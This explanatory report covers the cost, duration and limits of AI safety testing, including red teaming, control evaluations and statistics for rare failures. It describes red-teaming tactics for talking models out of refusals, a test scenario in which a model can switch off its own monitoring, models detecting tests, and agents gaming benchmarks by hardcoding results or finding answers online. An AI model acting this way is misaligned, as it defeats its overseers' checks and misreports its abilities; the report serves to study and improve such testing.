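# Why AI safety testing is expensive, slow and soon out of date, and why its results often fail to change the models

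## What safety tests are and what their results are for

An AI safety evaluation tests a model on tasks or in situations to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block harmful answers. The companies that build advanced models evaluate them, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. These outside groups depend largely on the companies' consent for access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law requires developers to bring in a third party, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

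*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of testing methods, defines an evaluation as work with a specific property or risk to assess, a method of gathering evidence about it, and a way of drawing conclusions from that evidence. A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets people compare models. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, consists of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, all the same size and centered the same way, so one team's score of 95% could be compared directly with another's 98%. Evaluators use benchmarks too, but Grey and Segerie want a safety evaluation to start with what could go wrong and work backward to the tests. They acknowledge that people use the two words loosely, and that a thorough benchmark can amount to an evaluation by itself.

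### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to its limit. The abilities that matter for safety are those that could enable harm, such as finding security flaws in software, deceiving people or helping to build a weapon. A propensity evaluation measures what a model does by default when it could act in several ways. A model might write malicious code competently on request but never do so unprompted, so its coding score wouldn't predict its default behavior. A single score can also mix ability with tendency. Grey and Segerie use truthfulness as an example. A model gives true answers when it has the right information and reports it honestly, so a rising truthfulness score may only mean that the model knows more.

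Evaluators test safeguards by trying to defeat them. Grey and Segerie reserve the term "control evaluation" for tests in which the AI system itself tries to get around monitoring or a shutdown procedure. Developers and institutes also test safeguards against people, such as a user who tries to talk a model out of a refusal.

Testers should handle a model differently depending on whether they want to measure its capability or its propensity. To measure capability, they try to get the model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. This is called elicitation, and without it a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Even with elicitation, a failure does not show that the model lacks an ability, though a success shows that it has one. To measure propensity, which is how the model ordinarily behaves, testers build situations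 that resemble real use. For instance, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the UK AI Security Institute simulates a model's work inside an AI company to learn whether the model would undermine safety research there.

### The main forms of test

In the simplest safety tests, testers send the model prompts about dangerous or abusive subjects and check whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or gives help that could do harm, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard describes the practice. The scores are easy to misread, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a count of refusals but give no help to a person in danger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, criticized this reliance on refusal rates in a paper dated November 13, 2026. It also recommended grading whole conversations, since a user can reach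 a harmful answer through a series of questions that each look harmless.

Agent tasks test a model's ability to act, such as by repairing a program or breaking into a practice network. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task. Agents don't take the same steps every time, so evaluators need many rollouts to estimate how often something happens.

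In red teaming, people or programs search for failures instead of following a fixed list of questions. A red teamer might present a request as fiction, falsely claim to be authorized, or keep rephrasing the request until the model stops refusing.

Uplift trials compare how people perform with and without AI help on a task that could be misused. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, which lets them attribute the difference in performance to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how organizations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, an American research organization, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version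 over another, a comparison with no human participants.

### One model from training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in its training. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior with chosen examples and rewards. Developers typically alternate between rounds of training and testing in this stage until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with filters, tools and an interface to make a product.

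The company's own staff may use the model well before any customer does. Bengio and colleagues call this internal deployment and note that outsiders know particularly little about it. Some models stay internal, at least for a time. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered one that the company had assessed but not released, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

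When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety in agent tasks, and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits its developer's intentions. Cards vary in how much they explain, and NPR found that they can give little detail about how a developer reached its results.

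Developers can test a model at any stage. While working on Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another of its models look for signs that Opus had refused or held back. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models for a short period just before release. Some testing continues after release, and the UK government says its institute examines leading systems both before and after deployment.

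### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the model first and can try a fix the same day they find a fault. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use automated tests, which OpenAI combines with expert reviews and Google DeepMind with specialist red teams. A developer may also test its rivals' models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to look for harmful behavior by agents that used models from six companies, including its own.

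The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025, is a government body that has been building an evaluation team since November 2023. On September 28, 2026, it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. In late September an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards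 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It mainly evaluates models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and it gets access to them through voluntary agreements. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models and checks developers' own safety arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, which it thought might have missed things because the model could detect that it was in a test. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets some free use of their products and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research studies whether models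 could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models' knowledge of biology. Independent groups like these bring specialist knowledge and new ideas for probing a model. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo and two others carry out assessments inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

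### What a result is for

A developer can use a test result to repair a model and to decide whether and how to release it. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR in September 2026 that developers test a model, fix the problems they find, test again, and then decide about release.

If a model is very capable at hacking, its developer might train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public, put a filter in front of it, or limit who gets access. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, more training may help. The developer then has to retest the model to find out whether the fix worked and what else it changed, because a model that has stopped helping attackers may also have stopped helping defenders. Anthropic's November paper distinguishes observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal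 tests, which show whether an intervention changed that behavior. A retest after a fix is causal, so it needs a comparable measurement from before the fix.

Developers can act on a test result without fixing the model. They can postpone a release and leave the model as it is, or describe the bad behavior in the system card and release the model anyway. Disclosure helps customers and other researchers know what to watch for, but it does not change how the model behaves.

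Experts disagree about how far to rely on test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. These views are compatible, because a test can be the best evidence available and still cover only a small part of the situations in which a model will be used.

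### Four separate obstacles

A test can fail to make a model safer for several reasons, which people often treat as one problem when they complain that testing "can't keep up".

A test's cost is the computing, staff and money it uses. Its duration is the calendar time from the day the testers get the model to the day somebody can act on what they found. Spending more on machines can shorten a test, because more rollouts can run at once, but some time limits don't depend on the budget. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and a larger budget would not have changed the release date.

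The shelf life of a test result is how long the result stays true of the model people are using. Further training, a better scaffold or a new tool can make it outdated. Reports also become outdated. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of July 15, a lag that Mowshowitz thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

Feedback means that a finding leads to a change in the model or its safeguards, and then to a new test of that change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2026), found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of 179 significant findings by outside evaluators. Because this count includes only what companies have documented publicly, it may miss fixes they made without saying so or without crediting the evaluator.

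A hypothetical case shows why it helps to distinguish out-of-date results from ignored ones. Suppose that in March a developer runs 500 biology questions on a checkpoint. The test costs little and is finished by evening. The developer then trains the model for two more months, connects it to web search and releases it in June, so the March score describes a model that no customer uses. In June the developer also pays ten specialists to spend two weeks red teaming the released version. They report a reliable way around its refusals, but the developer files the report and changes nothing. Rerunning the questions in June would have updated the score, but more testing would not have made the developer act on the report.

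## What it costs to run the tests

The computing cost of an agent evaluation is roughly the product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × runs per task × cost per rollout × scaffolds × checkpoints

Doubling any one of the five factors doubles the bill, and doubling all five multiplies it by 32. The wages of the people who write the tasks and read the results are an additional cost.

The cost of a rollout depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. Companies charge for this by the token, a unit about as long as a short word. An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task.

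### From one rollout to the full bill

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of agent tests in unusual detail. The team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, or about $1.84 each. Averaged across models, testing one model cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

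For $40,000, the leaderboard ran each pairing of model and scaffold only once, with at most two scaffolds per benchmark, as Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. A single run is weak evidence because agents vary from one attempt to the next. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), repeated runs of the same agent often differed in whether they met the minimum standard. The worst case was a task on estimating redshift, where more than half of the completed runs fell short. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that performance on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers require success in all eight runs. It also estimates that eight runs per combination would raise the leaderboard's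 bill to about $320,000.

Scaffolds multiply the cost again, and a more expensive one may not improve the model's results. Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test one pairing of model and scaffold on Online Mind2Web and $171 to test another, and the two scored within two percentage points of each other. The Hugging Face survey also cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33. *TeamBench* (2026) tested teams of agents and found a 61-fold difference in cost alongside a difference of only 4 points in pass rate. Safety evaluators can't simply pick the cheapest set-up, because they want to find the most a model can do, and nobody knows in advance which scaffold will show that.

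Long tasks raise the cost of each rollout. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running OpenAI's older model o1 as the agent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. A second model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria, which costs another $1,320. With hardware included, testing one agent costs about $9,500, and eight runs would cost more than $75,000. Many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark, so OpenAI also made a version that grades only the code and costs about $4,200.

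The last factor is how many checkpoints, or versions of a model saved during training, a developer tests. A developer that wants to know when a dangerous ability appeared, or whether later training undid a fix, has to run the same tests on each one. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 small and medium-sized models, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how training changes a model. For the smallest models, testing every checkpoint on a standard set of questions can cost more than the training did.

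### Why question sets shrink and agent tests don't

The obvious way to save money is to use fewer tasks, which works very well for benchmarks made of questions. In 2022 Stanford researchers tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task for about $100,000. A later analysis found that 100 to 200 times less computing would have produced nearly the same ranking. Other researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%. Such cuts work because models tend to differ on a small share of the questions, and the rest mostly confirm the ranking.

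Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, and each task takes a long attempt whose outcome varies from run to run. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset that worked well for last year's agents may not suit new ones. Ndzomga used records from eight benchmarks to look for a subset that would still work for new agents, and settled on the simple rule of keeping tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

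The reasoning comes from the statistics of school exams. If a share *p* of agents solves a task, the task's power to separate strong agents from weak ones is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when half the agents solve the task and about 0.05 when one in twenty does. A task that all or none of the agents solve does not help rank them.

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if the removed and remaining tasks cost about the same. The Hugging Face survey gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Tests in which the agent must train its own model hardly shrink. In MLE-Bench, for instance, an agent spends 24 hours on each of 75 data-science competitions, so one pass takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

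### Ranking models is easier than bounding a danger

These savings apply to ranking models. Ndzomga also tried to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark from the smaller set, but those predictions were much less accurate. The predicted rankings stayed close to the true ones throughout, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect match). But the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% under the easiest conditions to 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 54% on random splits of the agents.

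The models' ranking is easier to preserve than their scores because many errors affect all models alike. If a subset happens to be too easy, every score rises and the best model still comes first. That is enough for a customer choosing between two models. But a safety evaluator usually wants to know whether one model is above or below some level of danger, and a subset that is too easy or too hard will give the wrong answer. Ndzomga's rule also drops the tasks that fewer than 30% of attempts solved. Those tasks add little to a ranking, but they are where a new dangerous ability would show up first.

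Rare failures are harder still to bound. Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time.

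So 500 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6%. The table below applies the rule to an agent test, at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, and to a chat test with 500-token answers, at GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens. It leaves out the cost of grading.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Agent test | Chat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $1.50 |
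| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $150 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $15,000 |

Computing for chat answers is affordable even at low failure rates, but for agents it quickly gets expensive. The table's figures are also for one scaffold, one checkpoint and no failures. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, an agent used a million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

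The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand runs of one task can bound the failure rate on that task, but the evaluator needs a sample of tasks that resembles real use to draw broader conclusions.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Testers can learn more from a prompt than the success or failure that the rule of three counts. Two prompts may both get a refusal on the first try, although one would draw a harmful answer once in 50 tries and the other once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt, then uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set would be.

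Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the probability *p* that each one produces the harmful behavior.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that the relationship will be roughly straight for many kinds of data.
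4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were, and the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since the true rate may be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000. Even so, a tester learns far more from the forecast than from seeing no failures in 900 prompts.

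The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real prompts, that the ten riskiest already lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and that attackers do not adapt. With only ten points, an unlucky sample can tilt the line, and in practice attackers change their requests when one approach fails. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

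Estimating the probabilities takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. To count any useful answer as harmful, rather than only that sentence, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the altered version. They then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one, which corrects for the alteration. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with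 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

If the same saving applied to agents, the $55,000 test would cost about $2,750 to $5,500, but Angell and colleagues haven't shown that it does. They tested small models that answer a single message without extended reasoning, and they needed access to the models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators often don't.

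Angell and colleagues' results also give a reason to take the assumption about prompts seriously. They asked another model to reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to more than 1 in 4. Careful sampling of the original wording would have measured the risk from that wording accurately but badly understated the risk from rewordings. The researchers could still predict the worst case among unseen rewordings, but only because they had tested a random sample of rewordings from the same source.

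### How long to let the model work

Testers partly control the cost per rollout, because they usually cap the tokens a model may use on a task. With a low cap, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much difference the cap makes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they had to judge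 when they were done. The researchers also included results from two earlier cybersecurity tests with caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

The design shows how the factors multiply. Six models each made ten attempts at the 398 tasks in the five main benchmarks, for a total of 23,880 rollouts. That is slightly more than Kapoor and colleagues ran for their leaderboard, which used 2.5 billion tokens, but the caps in this design allowed up to about 330 billion. The actual number of tokens was lower because an attempt could end early.

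Higher token limits raised scores on most of the benchmarks. According to AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

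The institute also calculated time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a cybersecurity horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The lower budget therefore understated both the models' ability and their speed of progress, since the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions.

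More computation doesn't always improve results. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is consistent with the institute's result, because the reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before each step, while the institute mainly varied how long the model could keep working. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

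*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that all the agents it tested kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the last. Beyond that point, several separate attempts were a better use of the money than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model has to build on its earlier actions, such as breaking into a network. Evaluators of hacking ability may therefore have to pay for the long attempts.

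At GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million input tokens, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens costs about $3, and one that uses 50 million costs $62.50. These figures ignore the higher price of output and the discounts for text the model has already read. AISI's main cybersecurity set has 71 tasks with five attempts each, so testing one model would cost about $22,000 at 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with $1,100 at 2.5 million. AISI is trying to reduce this cost by forecasting high-budget performance from cheaper runs, and by finding the smallest token budget beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

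### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year on science questions and competition mathematics. Its estimate for software repair was similar, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all.

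Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold per year, depending on the benchmark. Costs across all models stayed flat or went up. These trends are compatible because newer models are often larger and use many more tokens. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost still rises tenfold.

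This trend does little to lower safety evaluators' costs, since they need to test the newest models. Reaching last year's best score may now cost a fifth or a tenth as much, but largely because newer, cheaper models can match it, and that doesn't make the most capable model any cheaper to test. Falling prices also make attacks cheaper. If prices keep falling at the same rate, an attack that takes $1,000 of computation today may cost $100 to $200 next year. Testing with a large budget can therefore reveal attacks that poorer attackers will soon be able to afford, which is a reason to do it even when few people could pay for those attacks now.

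### Are these sums trivial, and for whom?

Training an advanced model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The leaderboard's $40,000 is less than a tenth of one percent of that, and even the $320,000 version is well under one percent. A developer also runs its own model at cost rather than at the public price. The expense of a single test is therefore trivial for a developer, and one that skips a $55,000 test of a serious danger can't plausibly blame the money.

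It is less convincing for a whole testing program. Suppose a developer wanted to rule out 20 kinds of agent failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000, with three scaffolds at five checkpoints. That would take 300 tests at $55,000 each, or $16.5 million, which is between a sixth and a third of the training budget. No developer needs such a tight bound on every failure at every checkpoint, and some runs could serve several purposes. But the example shows why developers have to choose what to test thoroughly, even with budgets of this size.

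Comparing test costs with training budgets doesn't help outside researchers, who have no training budget. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, has cost as much as $2,829, which can be more than a graduate student's travel money for a year. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, support from two Princeton programs, and free credits from OpenAI for testing its models. Such credits make independent work possible, but they also make it cheaper to study the companies that offer them. Governments can pay for larger experiments, as the British government did for the tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues note that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over some of the testing that academics can't afford, but publish only part of their data.

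Some of the money pays for repeated work. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same model on the same benchmark and publish a single score without the records behind it. The Hugging Face survey argues that if evaluators shared full records in a common format, using each expensive result even twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests. The survey promotes its writers' own format, so they have an interest in the idea, and it gives no calculation to support the comparison. Shared records would also help with quality. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for when they found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark used to test it.

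## The human work of building tests and reading results

Kapoor and colleagues discovered the faulty scaffold only when they searched the records of runs they had already paid for. A computing bill doesn't include this work. Before a test runs, somebody has to decide which danger to look for, write the tasks, check that each one has a solution, and measure how well skilled people do on them. People then have to handle elicitation, grade the results, and read what the model did.

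An evaluator can build most of a test once and reuse it until the tasks become too easy or leak into training data. But the evaluator has to repeat the elicitation and grading, and read the results again, for every new model and often for every new scaffold.

### Choosing a danger and writing the tasks

Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, the steps involved, and which steps AI could make easier. Each task represents one or more of these steps. When the model itself is the possible source of harm, the list of things that could go wrong has no obvious end. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes the second version of a tool that uses models to test other models, reports that when creating new scenarios, the team spent most of its time listing possible behaviors. They drew on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.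 They then drafted scenarios, dropped the redundant or unclear ones, and tried the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily.

In one scenario from the first version, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tested model acts as a hospital's clinical support system. The patient files include a memo showing that managers track the cost of the model's recommendations and shut down systems that favor expensive treatments. The model can edit the file that controls this monitoring. The scenario tests whether the model switches off the monitoring before recommending a costly but effective treatment.

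Such a scenario is hard to write well. The records have to be believable, no character can suggest sabotage, and the temptation has to be noticeable without looking planted. When Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios subtler, some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The team read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the opportunity, so the lower scores were weak evidence of better behavior.

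Evaluators also have to check that a competent person could solve each task with the files and tools supplied, and that the scoring program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Evaluators who don't test a do-nothing agent can miss this kind of flaw and credit other agents with skill they may not have.

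Even a finished benchmark takes work to install. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting one up could take a person-week before they built shared software to do it. They still had to make repairs, for instance when OpenAI changed its interface and broke several scaffolds.

### When the material itself is expensive

For some tests, the material costs more than the labor. In July 2026, Chris Canal, chief executive of the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Models would have to find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Published vulnerabilities make a weaker test because a model may have been trained on descriptions of them.

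Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market. He put the price at $50,000 to $100,000 each and said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 vulnerabilities for a benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone wrote a task. Once the software's maker repairs a flaw or its details become public, testers can no longer use it to check whether a model can discover something new. But while they keep it secret, the software's users remain exposed.

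One AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the testers would have no known answer to score against, and the agent might probe systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

### Measuring skilled people

An agent's score means little without something to compare it with. RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, compares agents with human experts. In each of its seven environments, people and agents get the same eight-hour limit and the same hardware, one to six H100s (powerful AI processors).

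METR collected 71 attempts by experts, or about ten per environment. If every attempt used the full eight hours, they took 568 hours in total, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the attempts would cost $56,800, not counting the time to recruit the experts or the computing they used. One expert pass through all seven environments would cost $5,600 at that wage. The Hugging Face survey puts the computing for one pass by an agent at $140 to $840, so the expert's time would cost at least six times as much as the agent's computing.

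METR can compare every later model with the same 71 human attempts, which makes the expense easier to justify. But the comparison is useful only while the tasks are hard enough, and METR is already short of tasks long enough for the best models. Ten human attempts at each of seven week-long tasks would take 2,800 hours, or $280,000 at the same assumed wage of $100 an hour. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes a typical expert.

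### What starts again with each model

Elicitation takes new work because the set-up that suited the last model may not suit the next. On a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one, doing so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's scaffold may therefore underestimate it.

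Faults in the software between tester and model can also lower scores. When GPT-5 came out, a library that many scaffolds use to connect to models did not yet support its reasoning feature. When Anthropic tested GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 through an intermediary service, the models often failed to call their tools in the right format, which made them ineffective and their results hard to interpret. Somebody has to notice when a fault like this causes a low score, before anyone reports the score as a limit of the model.

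Grading is quick when a program can do it, for example by running the code an agent has written. Grading open-ended work requires criteria and judgment. PaperBench has 8,316 criteria for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. The benchmark's makers had to write them only once, but a grader must apply a paper's criteria to every new attempt at that paper.

The full cost of expert grading may recur. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgment on executive decisions, acknowledges that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also warns that an organization gradually loses access to the experts who took part. Once those experts are unavailable, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study.

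### What the transcripts show

A transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did during a rollout. The leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens are roughly 1.9 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 working years to read them, though much of the text repeats from one call to the next.

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that searches transcripts with language models. They wrote descriptions of the behavior they wanted to find, had Docent flag matching passages in 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of the flags by hand. Checking flags shows how many are correct, but not how many cases Docent missed.

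In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one problem in the test environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or unavailable software. The scores counted these like any other failure. Some of the agents might have failed anyway, so the problems caused fewer than 40% of the failures, but the scores alone don't show how many. In a test for a dangerous ability, this kind of error makes a model look safer than it is.

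Conflicting instructions caused some of the other failures. The instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information. The scaffold's instructions required them to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents explained why they had not answered, and the scoring program treated the explanation as an answer.

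Other hidden problems raised scores. In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On the two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more in evaluations, so reading results for signs of cheating may become more important.

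A score can also hide the behavior a safety evaluator is looking for. An agent that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting a web task gets zero, the same score as an agent that declines to answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had paid with the wrong card in flight-booking tasks.

### How AI tools do part of the work

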